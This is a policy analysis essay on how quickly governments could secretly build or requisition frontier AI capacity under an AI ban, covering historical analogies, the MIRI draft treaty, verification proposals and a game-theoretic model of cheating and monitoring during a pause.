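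However, a facility's size only makes it easier to find. Western intelligence knew that the Sverdlovsk plant existed but could not prove what it made. It would be similarly hard to prove what a large data centre was being used for if its operator said it was serving customers.

Equipment supply is a bigger difference. Biopreparat needed fermenters and nutrients, which drug companies use everywhere, and Soviet public health scientists collected dangerous microbes from the wild. Even now, export controls on such equipment are hard to enforce because it has many innocent uses. In 1995 Iraq negotiated with Russia to buy a 5,000-litre fermenter, supposedly for making animal feed. Iraq had used a similar plant before 1991 to produce anthrax and botulinum toxin.

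A secret project would need tens of thousands of advanced AI chips, which come from a handful of suppliers. Most governments could not get that many unnoticed. This constraint is weakest for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because the US government already owns the El Capitan supercomputer and China makes its own chips.

Governments could hide AI programmes in civilian facilities at least as easily as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme, because a commercial data centre can switch from serving customers to training a model. But an AI agreement could avoid one weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention, which defines violations by their purpose and so let Soviet officials describe almost any experiment as defensive. If the agreement set a numerical limit on training compute, any run above that limit would be a violation, whatever purpose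 the government claimed for it.

A secret AI programme would need far fewer people than Biopreparat, which had about 9,000 scientists and engineers. A few hundred good researchers might be enough to train a frontier model. Fewer people could leak the secret, but it would be harder to mislead them about their work. A Soviet technician could believe he was helping to make a vaccine, but engineers who keep tens of thousands of chips running on one job for a month know they are training a very large model. Their government would have to persuade them that the work was legal or necessary.

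An AI agreement shouldn't rely on defectors to reveal secret research. Pasechnik was the first person from Biopreparat to reach the West, 15 years after it was founded. If Biopreparat employed an average of 4,500 scientists and engineers over that time, there was one defection per 67,500 person-years of work. At that rate, a secret project with 500 researchers would average one defection every 135 years. This rate is uncertain because it rests on a single case, and Soviet scientists could seldom travel. AI researchers in democracies could talk to a journalist much more easily, but a closed state could probably keep a small AI team quiet for as long as it needed.

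The most worrying difference is that a small secret effort could be more valuable in AI than in biological weapons. The Soviet Union hid its weapons so well that they could not deter anyone, and it never used them in a war. A government could use a secret AI model every day for espionage, cyberattacks or research without admitting that it had one. If a ban had frozen everyone else's models, even a modest programme could produce the best model in the world. The government could then copy the weights to other sites as easily as Biopreparat could send out a seed culture, though it would need chips at each site to run the model.

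A small effort might also make later cheating easier. The Convention's negotiators left research out of their ban, and an AI agreement that limited only large training runs would leave a similar gap. Scientists could legally test better training methods on small models, as the Swiss team did for Apertus, and their government could delay the one large, illegal run until those methods had reduced the number of chips required.

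## How quickly a state could build or take over frontier capacity

The Soviet Union already had laboratories, staff and generals committed to biological weapons when it decided to cheat on the treaty banning them. As far as is publicly known, no government has a frontier AI programme, so one that wanted to start one after a ban could build up staff and computers over several years or try to take over a company that already has both. The type of ban matters too, because some bans would make a state programme illegal and others would make it the only legal way to do frontier research.

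### The fear that defence research would take the lead

Some critics of a pause think it would create the state programmes that do not exist today. In an online discussion about whether to support a campaign for a pause, one critic argued that some AI research already happens in a defence context, and that people can ignore it only because companies are ahead. The critic called the apparent absence of frontier research in the military "fragile". Governments could probably pause only private work, the critic argued, and defence research would then become the frontier in about three years. A later pause would need a treaty against secret military research, which the critic considers impossible.

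The critic gave no calculation for the three years. In the same comment, the critic claimed that states are known to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on mostly secret military research. That looks too high for the United States alone, since the Pentagon's entire budget for research, development and testing has recently been around $150 billion a year, and much of it is unclassified. A small part of that budget would still pay for a frontier programme.

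Similar objections came up in a 2023 debate among people who already thought AI was dangerous. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, argues that any country could leave an agreement to pause AI, develop it alone and perhaps become richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. He compares this with tax havens, which survive because each one profits from undercutting the others. But a country can become a tax haven by changing its laws, whereas training a frontier model also takes a huge number of scarce chips.

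In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) assumes that only some countries would pause. She expects illegal laboratories in the pausing countries to train models remotely on computers abroad, and the researchers who care least about safety to join laboratories in countries without a pause. She also expects governments outside the agreement to promote their own AI industries to get ahead. Her argument is mainly about foreign rivals and illegal private work, so it only indirectly supports the fear of military research at home.

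Another participant was more concerned about the concentration of power. He argued that a pause affecting all the leading laboratories equally would probably help others catch up, but that a pause affecting only half of them would let the other half pull further ahead. By the same reasoning, a pause that exempted the government would leave it as the only developer in the country free to advance.

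### Whether secrecy would slow the research

A participant in the online discussion replied that driving AI research underground would be a very good thing. They argued that each breakthrough is almost impossible without the one before, so if a secret team can't share its latest breakthrough, nobody outside the team can work on the next.

Suppose a team needs a year on average to make the next breakthrough and is equally likely to succeed at any moment. If ten such teams work on it and the first to succeed publishes each time, the field will advance about every five weeks. A team working in secret without the others' results will still need a year on average for each advance.

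The reply applies better to small illegal groups than to governments. It concerns lone researchers and small cells that could not publish, sell services or raise money from investors. A state programme would have plenty of money and could put ten teams in one place to share everything. It would also start with all the research published before the ban. AI companies already keep their best training methods secret and still make fast progress, though they learn from each other's products and hire each other's staff.

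Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* argues that pooling several companies' chips in one central project could speed up the work, but that such a project would probably be more bureaucratic and that having fewer separate projects could reduce innovation. Secrecy would make both problems worse. The Soviet biological weapons programme, despite its size, still stockpiled only ordinary strains in 1990. A secret state programme would therefore probably advance more slowly than today's companies, but it could still take the lead if a ban had stopped them.

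### What the ban covers

*Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of the 2023 debate about pausing AI, reports that participants could not agree on what "pause" meant. But they broadly agreed that a successful pause would ban frontier models, for example those trained with more compute than GPT-4, and would regulate smaller models or leave them alone. This leaves open whether the ban would apply to governments.

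The three-year forecast fits a domestic rule that stops companies but exempts the state. Under such a rule, a government programme would be legal, could recruit openly and would have a fixed target. If American companies had to stop at 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a defence laboratory could train the country's largest model by using slightly more. But the rule would not stop companies in other countries, so the American military might lead at home and still trail a Chinese company. Officials would probably cite that as a reason to start the programme.

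A treaty that bound states as well as companies would make the same programme a violation, so the government would have to hide it or withdraw from the treaty. But if the treaty limited only training, the chips would stay in commercial data centres, where the operators could switch them back to training fairly quickly. Such a treaty would make it riskier to start a programme, but the programme would not take much longer.

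A wider ban could also control the chips. States would register large computers, let inspectors monitor them and perhaps limit the production of new chips. To cheat, a government would have to hide chips before the controls began, divert them later or make its own, which could take much longer than three years.

Barnett doubts control of hardware could hold for long. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, so he thinks a ban that raised the cost of chips by 1,000% might lose its effect in about a decade. The arithmetic is right, since an elevenfold increase takes about three and a half halvings to undo, or roughly seven to ten years. But the estimate assumes that hardware keeps improving at the old rate, which is unlikely if the ban covers most chip production.

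Better training methods could weaken the controls sooner. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. At that rate, a state would need only a sixteenth as much compute after three years. The estimate is very uncertain and comes from a field where researchers published freely. A ban that also restricted research would slow this progress, but enforcing it would mean controlling what scientists may study and publish.

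### Exemptions for national security

Lawmakers already exempt some government AI from regulation. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" that carries out the work. A private company that builds such a system for a defence ministry gets the same exemption as the ministry. The exclusion also covers practices that the Act otherwise prohibits.

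The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights has a similar exemption. Under Article 3(2), governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, though these activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. Another paragraph excludes national defence from the convention altogether.

Neither text bans frontier training, so both are only indirect evidence of what a ban would look like. Arms treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, bind governments directly and have no general exemption for national security, because governments were the main developers of these weapons.

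A ban on frontier AI could follow either tradition. Since companies do nearly all the research today, lawmakers may treat the ban as business regulation and copy the usual exemption for governments. This weakens the case for acting before states have programmes. A government without a programme has less to give up, but it is also less likely to notice that the exemption would let it start one, and other governments have less reason to object to the exemption.

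### Taking over a company

Requisition, in which a government takes control of a company's computers, staff or models by legal order, could be the fastest way to get a complete programme. In the United States, the most likely legal basis is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the President require companies to accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work. The President can also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence.

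These powers could be enough to direct chips and cloud computing to a government project. To control the general distribution of chips in the civilian market, the President would also have to find that they were scarce and essential to defence, and that the government could not get enough of them any other way without serious disruption. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that lawyers particularly doubt whether the government could go this far without approval from Congress or the courts.

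The Act doesn't cover employment contracts, so the President can't use it to make researchers work for the government. He also can't use it to seize a company outright, because Congress let the original law's power to requisition property lapse in 1953.

President Truman had tried to act without such a law the year before. In April 1952 he seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The mills kept running under their own managers, and in June the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to take them. A court could also return a seized AI laboratory to its owners, but it could not be sure of recovering every copy of the model weights.

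The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act during its dispute with Anthropic in February 2026. Hegseth set a Friday deadline for the company to accept the Pentagon's terms. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that officials said they could invoke the Act to use Anthropic's software without the company's agreement. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress had passed the Act to mobilise the country's industry, not to help officials "extort American companies" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026).

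Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argues that whether the government can legally compel the company depends on what it demands, and that ambiguities in the law help both sides. An order for more of a service the company already sells would probably be the easiest to defend. An order to drop the company's conditions of use would be harder to defend, and an order to train a new model or hand over the weights would be harder still. The courts apparently never had to decide, because the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk instead.

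The US government may be able to get most of what it wants without taking over a company. According to an article in the Cairo Review, it is likely to increase its control in stages. It would first demand information about training runs and then attach conditions to training and release. Later it might direct companies' computing capacity and move some development into classified projects. Nationalisation would come only if these measures failed or after a crisis, partly because it would raise difficult questions about compensation, intellectual property and the constitution. The article also cites President Trump's interest in the government owning shares in leading laboratories, as it already does in the chipmaker Intel.

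The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington further: a model crossing a recognised danger threshold, officials learning too late about a major training run, the military becoming dependent on frontier models, or China making a breakthrough. A ban on private research is not on the list, but it would make a takeover easier in one respect, because a company that could no longer train better models would have less to lose by working for the state.

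Other governments have emergency powers. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers make regulations to requisition property in a serious emergency, but these lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources, with compensation, once the country has mobilised. The Chinese government would probably rely on its ordinary influence over companies first.

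### Contracts, researchers and existing weights

If a ban exempted national security work, a defence ministry could also hire an AI company to continue research that the company had to stop doing for private customers. The company would keep its staff together and its computers running, so the work might restart within weeks. The ministry could demand a contract that gave it control of the research agenda and the model weights.

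The cost would be high but manageable for the United States. Renting the equivalent of the 850,000 H100 chips that OpenAI used for research and development in 2025 would cost about $15 billion a year at $2 a chip-hour, or about a tenth of the Pentagon's research budget. Salaries and data would add to the cost, and the company might want compensation for lost sales.

Governments without a frontier company could hire researchers who lost their jobs to a ban. A small experienced team can produce a large model quickly, as the United Arab Emirates showed when it released Falcon 40B nine months after starting on the software. But some researchers would refuse to work for a military programme, and others couldn't get clearance for secret work. An American security clearance often takes many months, and non-citizens usually can't get one, which rules out many of the foreign researchers at American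 laboratories.

The quickest way for a state to get a capable model is to use existing weights. Any government can download open-weight models, but contracts and technical protections may stop the Pentagon from copying the company models that run on its classified networks.

Building on existing weights takes much less compute than training a model from scratch, as Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern models show. But to continue training, a team also needs suitable data, software that works with the model, and some idea of how the original developer trained it.

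Model weights might eventually make up for a state's shortage of research staff. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that models were getting closer to improving themselves without human intervention. If a state's copy of a model could do much of the research, the state would need fewer experts to produce a better one. A ban that came after models reached this point would therefore leave states with a much faster route to frontier capacity than an earlier ban would.

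### How often Washington has controlled major inventions

One researcher estimated how likely the American government is to control the first AGI by studying a list of important technologies from 1880 to 2023, including the car, the computer and the laser. The government counted as controlling a technology if it could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying it. By this test, it controlled 7.7 of 27.5 technologies, or 28%. The 7.7 is a fraction because several parties developed some of the technologies together.

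The government controlled 35% of projects from the world wars and the Cold War, compared with 19% of those from other years. It also controlled three of the eight projects (38%) that would cost more than a billion dollars at today's scale, compared with 24% of the cheaper ones. People who worked mainly for the government completed more than three quarters of the projects it controlled, and contractors completed the rest. Present American policy on frontier AI instead relies on companies to build the models.

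These numbers are rough. Moving one expensive project from one group to the other would change its percentage by more than 12 points, and the list leaves out major inventions such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Comparing war with peace also largely means comparing the years from the First World War to the end of the Cold War with the years before and after.

The study counts who controlled a technology when it was invented, so it doesn't measure how often the government took over a field that companies already led. None of its scenarios includes a ban that stops the companies. But it does suggest that government control of a major, expensive technology is common enough to plan for, especially during a conflict with another great power.

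### A 64-day training run

The final training run is a fairly small part of the time a state would need. Suppose that a government had 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the number that the Energy Department originally planned for its Solstice supercomputer. Each can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that speed, the whole machine would perform

100,000 × 0.4 × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) = 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second.

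A run the size of Grok 4's would then take

(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (9 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 5.6 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 64 days. Truman's seizure of the steel mills lasted only 55 days, so a legal challenge could move about as fast as the run. If the government already held the weights of a frontier model and wanted to add a tenth as much training, it would need less than a week.

An inexperienced team would probably take longer. The Swiss team behind Apertus got about 32% of its chips' theoretical speed during training, and failures and other interruptions appear to have increased the total chip time by about half. A team with the same chip efficiency and interruptions would need about 120 days instead of 64.

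The calculation also leaves out experiments, which used more of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 than final runs did. If a state's experiments used only as much computing as its final run, they would add another 64 days on the same machine. A team that could not hire people who had worked at a leading company would probably need much longer, because it would repeat mistakes that the companies had already made but not disclosed.

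Getting enough data would be another problem. A model with 500 billion active parameters would need about 170 trillion training tokens to use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly eight times as many as the 32-billion-parameter K2 Horizon model used. A developer can use part of the compute for reinforcement learning instead, but would then need many tasks whose answers a computer can check. Companies have spent years collecting such tasks and learning from what their users do. A government could requisition this material along with the computers, but would not get it by downloading an open-weight model.

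The figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP may already be out of date. The largest unpublished run is estimated at 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take the same machine about 11 months, or about 20 months at the Swiss team's pace. Without a ban, the frontier would also keep advancing while the government built its data centre.

### How long a state would need

The best argument for the forecast of three years is that the frontier would stop advancing if private companies paused. A large data centre takes about two years to build, and in that time the government could hire staff, collect data and run experiments on smaller machines. A training run the size of Grok 4's might then take four months, or eight if the first attempt failed. Three years is a reasonable estimate for a government that starts with little except money and can buy the chips. It is probably too short if the companies had reached 2.5 × 10²⁷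 FLOP before they paused, unless the government built a larger machine.

If a domestic rule exempts the state, the United States would probably need less than three years to gain frontier capacity. The government could contract with a company that already had the people, data and computers, and might have a new frontier model within a year. China could do much the same, although its companies have less computing power.

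A treaty that bound states but left the chips in place would slow a government's effort to build or take over frontier capacity mainly by making the work illegal. Company managers and engineers would have to agree to break the treaty or believe that their government had found a lawful way around it. A government that could rely on their cooperation might still succeed within a year or two.

If the ban also controlled chips, the time a state needed would depend mostly on how many chips it had hidden or could make itself. A country that imported all its chips and had declared them honestly might need a decade or more, or might never succeed while the controls held. China would have a better chance because it has its own chip industry. Inspectors there would have to account for existing machines, such as Sugon's 100,000-chip system, as well as new production.

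## What draft agreements require of states, and how long they could hold

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, one of the most detailed drafts of an AI ban, would bind governments as strictly as companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and whose president is Nate Soares, published it in November 2025. Its treaty text has no general exemption for national security. Each government that joined would promise not to carry out large training runs or allow them on its territory. The aim is to prevent superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

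### Who decides, and where the limits lie

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join later. The two would form an Executive Council that could act only by unanimous agreement. A Coalition Technical Body of specialists would track chips, review training runs and classify research, and either country could veto its decisions.

MIRI's researchers want nearly every country to join eventually. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

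The draft would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer would have to submit its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site before starting a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of models that existed before the agreement would have a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP. The technical body could make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

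MIRI's researchers chose low limits because nobody can reliably predict how much training makes a model dangerous. The main limit is one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Falcon 180B used almost four times the limit and Apertus more than six times, though both are far below today's frontier.

The limit on further training would also stop much of what Shanghai AI Laboratory does, since the further training that produced Intern-S1 used more than eight times the compute the draft permits. Even some safety research would need approval. Chinese and American inspectors would have had to sign off on the largest model in the poisoned-data study that Britain's AI Security Institute took part in, because training it used more than 10²² FLOP.

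A limit this low weakens the argument that governments have little to give up. Public institutions in the United Arab Emirates, Switzerland and China would have to stop research they now do openly, whereas a limit near the present frontier would affect almost none of it. The Pentagon would lose less because, by the earlier estimate, it could still have a company adapt a model to ten million classified reports without asking for approval.

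### Tracking chips and restricting research

Inspectors can enforce a limit on training only if they know where the chips are. The draft gives governments 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about a week to complete a training run of 10²² FLOP and two years for one of 10²⁴.

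Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and other monitoring to check for prohibited training. If inspectors could not tell what a facility was doing, the operator would have to switch its chips off. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the Executive Council could cap annual production to keep countries from stockpiling chips before leaving the agreement.

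The draft restricts research as well, because better methods would gradually make the training limit meaningless. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After four years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve as much as

3⁴ × 10²⁴ ≈ 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

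does now, which is above the threshold for a state frontier programme. Governments would therefore have to stop research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also restrict the design of more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing diseases or discovering drugs, could continue.

Checking what people are thinking about is harder than counting chips. MIRI's researchers estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of whom are critical to frontier work. Inspectors could interview such people, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Each government would also set up an agency to enforce the rules on its own researchers. A government that wanted to cheat would control the agency meant to catch it, so the interviews by foreign officials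 would matter a great deal.

### What the draft says about secret state projects

The draft lists two main threats to the agreement, countries that do not join and secret projects backed by member states. MIRI's researchers think that states probably do not run large secret AI facilities today. They expect governments to start doing so as they recognise how important superintelligence would be to their security, and they cite this as a reason not to delay an agreement.

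The United States and China would each use their intelligence services to look for violations, and the technical body would pass everything it learned to both. People who reported secret projects could get asylum for themselves and their families. Other governments could ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours.

The Executive Council must approve each of these inspections by consensus, and the United States and China both sit on it. Either country could therefore apparently block an inspection of its own territory, which is a serious weakness because these two countries are the best able to run a secret programme. If one blocked an inspection, the other could still cite its own intelligence to accuse it of cheating, but would have no right to enter the site.

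The draft also lets the technical body rely more on automatic monitoring at military and intelligence sites and give foreign inspectors less physical access there. MIRI's researchers argue that this would make the agreement easier for governments to accept, though other members might find it unfair. Inspectors might also see least at the sites where a state programme would be most likely. The El Capitan supercomputer, which does classified nuclear weapons work, could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 16 hours, so occasional visits would not guard against such a run.

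The low limit gives other governments some protection. MIRI's researchers consider sites with more than 100,000 H100s hard to hide and think intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000. They are less sure about sites with 1,000. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, 1,000 H100s could exceed the draft's limit in about a month but would need four years to reach 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. As long as the restrictions on research held, a small secret site could therefore break the rules long before it produced a frontier model by today's standards.

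If the Council found a violation, it could impose more monitoring, require the country to give up chips or call for sanctions. The draft also allows targeted cyberattacks and military strikes as a last resort. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and help the others make sure it did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. A government that had decided to race to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply.

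### Plan A and an allied project

Other designs would let governments continue frontier AI research under agreed conditions. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises one of these, Plan A, published by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. Under Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They keep improving their models until these match top human experts, pause in 2035 and start again in 2040. During the pause, both countries declare their computing power and train models only in data centres that inspectors have audited. They also open their research to each other.

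Plan A would give governments six years to build programmes of their own before the pause in 2035. By then, a pause could look more like a treaty between nuclear powers than a preventive ban. It would also leave very capable models in use. MIRI's researchers warn that once models can do much of the work of AI research, governments will have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would require much more intrusive inspections.

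Plan A requires less of governments at the start and sets a date for resuming. MIRI's researchers think a pause of about five years could reduce the danger substantially, but they are not confident it would be long enough.

Another proposal would have the United States build advanced AI with its allies. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on the example of the organisation that built the first global satellite communications system. The United States and ten other countries founded Intelsat in 1964. The Americans started with about 61% of the votes, and their partners gained access to a technology they could not easily have developed alone.

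An allied AI project could work in a similar way, with the United States in the lead and other governments contributing money, chips or researchers in return for access and a say. If those governments controlled the staff, agenda and model weights, the project would be a state frontier programme. It would also leave China out. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. An American-led AI project would give the Chinese government a strong reason to turn its companies' work into a national project.

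The MIRI draft suggests that governments might one day lift the ban if, among other things, they had created a cautious, globally monitored joint project. MIRI disagrees with supporters of an allied project mainly about when such a project should begin and whether it should include rivals.

### What researchers say about verification

Recent papers on verification are fairly optimistic about known data centres and less so about secret ones. The 2025 paper *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but argues that physical access can often take their place, for example if inspectors can visit a data centre and examine the equipment.

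*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. The layers are largely independent, so a state that got past one could still be caught by another. But some of the technology still has to be built and tested against determined opponents.

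MIRI's researchers draw on an earlier estimate that secure on-chip monitoring would take two to five years to develop. Until then, they would rely on inspectors who were always on site, so a ban next year would be intrusive. Waiting for better tools could make inspections less intrusive, but governments would have more chips to find and perhaps more state programmes to inspect.

Detection also has to come early enough, because a country may gain little from discovering a secret project after its rival has taken the lead. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies how much time a country would have and how that time changes during a pause.

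### How a follower catches up

The model has a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. It measures their AI on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers, and at 1 it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader would need 18 months to go from 0 to 1.

The follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it learns from what the leader has already done. In the simplest version,

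the follower's monthly progress = a + δG.

Here *a* is the progress from its own research, *G* is the gap between the two countries and *δ* is the share of that gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

Diffusion is fast while the gap is wide, but slows as the follower runs out of things to learn from the leader. The follower must close the rest of the gap mostly through its own research, so erasing a six-month lead takes longer than six months.

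Gan assumes a catch-up time of 12 months, based on the AI Futures Project's judgement. With a six-month lead, this implies that the follower gets about 80% of its initial progress from diffusion, or 81% in the fuller version of the model, where research speeds up over time.

If both countries agree to pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but they keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that four times as much computing power only doubles the speed of research. After a year of the pause, the follower could therefore do research twice as fast as at the start.

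If the follower starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it waits a year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, only 5.7. By then the leader appears to be just as far ahead, but has less than half as much time to notice the cheating and respond.

A follower with more computing power is more dangerous from the start. If it has as much computing power as the leader and relies only on its own research, it can close a six-month gap in 4.4 months.

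### Why monitoring can become too expensive

The model then asks whether both countries would voluntarily keep to the agreement. It gives each country the following payoffs, in arbitrary units:

- 2.5 if both countries pause
- 3.2 if it cheats and the other country does not respond in time
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it waits while the other races ahead

Without monitoring, each country would do better by cheating, whatever the other did. Monitoring changes this because a country that discovers cheating can restart its own programme, which reduces the cheater's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0.

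Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a secret project, and *w* the number of months in which exposure would still be useful. The chance that the other country misses the project for all of that time is e^(−mw). Keeping the agreement pays at least as well as cheating when

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw),

which simplifies to m ≥ 0.383/w. With 12 months to respond, monitoring needs to expose a project at a rate of about 0.032 times a month, or once every 31 months on average. At that rate, a cheater has only a 32% chance of being caught in time. This is just enough to make cheating unattractive on these payoffs, but a country that did cheat would still succeed about two times out of three.

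Monitoring also costs money. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27 × m. Since a country gains only 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, it will pay for a rate of at most

1.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.0556 a month.

At that rate, monitoring can deter cheating only if the other country has at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.9 months to respond. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, both countries could still buy enough monitoring to deter cheating, but it would cost them more than the agreement was worth.

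The table gives the last month in which Gan finds that cooperation is possible under different assumptions.

| Change to the main example | Cooperation possible until |
|---|---|
| No change | month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | not possible at all |
| The leader needs one month to restart | month 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | month 10.9 |
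| Computing power doubles every three months | month 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | month 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | not possible at all |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead would be decisive | month 12.4 |

The figure of 31.8 months comes from an example that assumes a planned pause of 36 months. After month 31.8, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up, so the model no longer applies. Cooperation does not necessarily fail at that point.

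Cheaper monitoring matters most between closely matched rivals. If monitoring cost half as much, countries would need only about 3.4 months to respond. That is less than the 4.4 months a follower with the leader's computing power needs to catch up, so the two could at least begin a pause, which they could not do at the full cost.

### How far to trust the dates

The dates depend heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. The model derives its payoffs from the values it places on survival and strategic control, and Gan says that no evidence guides those values. The cost of monitoring is also illustrative. In the game, a race carries a 40% chance of catastrophe and a joint pause 10%. Gan's separate simulations give 80% for a race and 2.3% for a 36-month pause. If the game uses the simulated risks instead, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would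 be so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than respond to cheating, so its threat to restart would not be believable.

Another of the model's assumptions is that overtaking the leader during the pause is decisive. But in the main simulation, the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. For the assumption to hold, the follower's temporary lead would have to be valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use its better AI in a conflict before the leader recovered.

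The dates are probably also too late because the model includes only the expense of monitoring. Coe and Vaynman argue that states often refuse inspections because these reveal military secrets. If governments took that into account, they would accept less monitoring and the agreement would fail sooner. Even when cooperation is possible in the model, a race is also possible, because a country that expects the other to race does best by racing too.

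If computing power keeps growing during a pause, cheaters can catch up faster and the other side has less time to respond. This general result is more convincing than any particular date, because it would still hold with different payoffs, which might make the agreement last much longer or prevent it from ever beginning.

As a follower's research capacity grows, it needs less time to catch up, which is a reason to prefer agreements that slow this growth. The MIRI draft would do so by letting governments cap chip production and by restricting research on better chips. If the follower's capacity stopped growing altogether, its catch-up time would stay the same throughout the pause. A treaty that limited training but let companies keep building data centres would become steadily harder to enforce.

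Plan A would be harder to maintain because its five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in the main example. The comparison is rough, since Plan A pauses when models match top human experts, near the upper end of Gan's scale, while the example pauses at the lower end. But governments would probably need cheaper monitoring or slower growth in computing power to maintain a five-year pause.

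### What this implies for state capacity

Gan models countries, not the agencies inside them, so applying the model to state capacity is an inference. In the model, when the follower cheats, its whole national effort restarts in secret. A defence ministry with a small programme of its own would have fewer chips and researchers, so it would usually take longer to catch up.

Under the simple formula, a secret programme that could do only half as much research of its own as the follower in the main example would need about 16 months to catch up instead of 12. Growth in computing power would shorten that somewhat. A government that took over a leading company could catch up in much closer to 12 months, or even sooner if it had more computing power than Gan assumes.

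There is some case for an early ban, because a state with no frontier staff or secure computers of its own would probably need more time to cheat. Other countries would then have longer to respond and could spend less on monitoring. But the advantage depends on how quickly the state could gain control of private companies. The United States and China have the strongest companies, so a ban signed before they had state programmes might give other countries only a few extra months of warning.

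Under this model, negotiators also have reason to pay at least as much attention to chips as to who employs the researchers, because a commercial data centre could shorten the warning time almost as much as a military one if the government could requisition it. A treaty that copied the national security exemptions in existing AI laws would shorten the warning time further.

### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

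Governments are much closer to sharing warnings about AI accidents than to banning frontier research. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost the same except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next round of talks was due by November.

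In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave some idea of the agenda. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and would warn each other promptly about serious incidents. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue* gives a similar account. There appears to be no public report that the November round took place.

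Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that to set up the incident channel, both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to share. He suggested that a likely case would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Washington has started on the first step through the Super Intelligence Force, which is building a reporting system for American companies.

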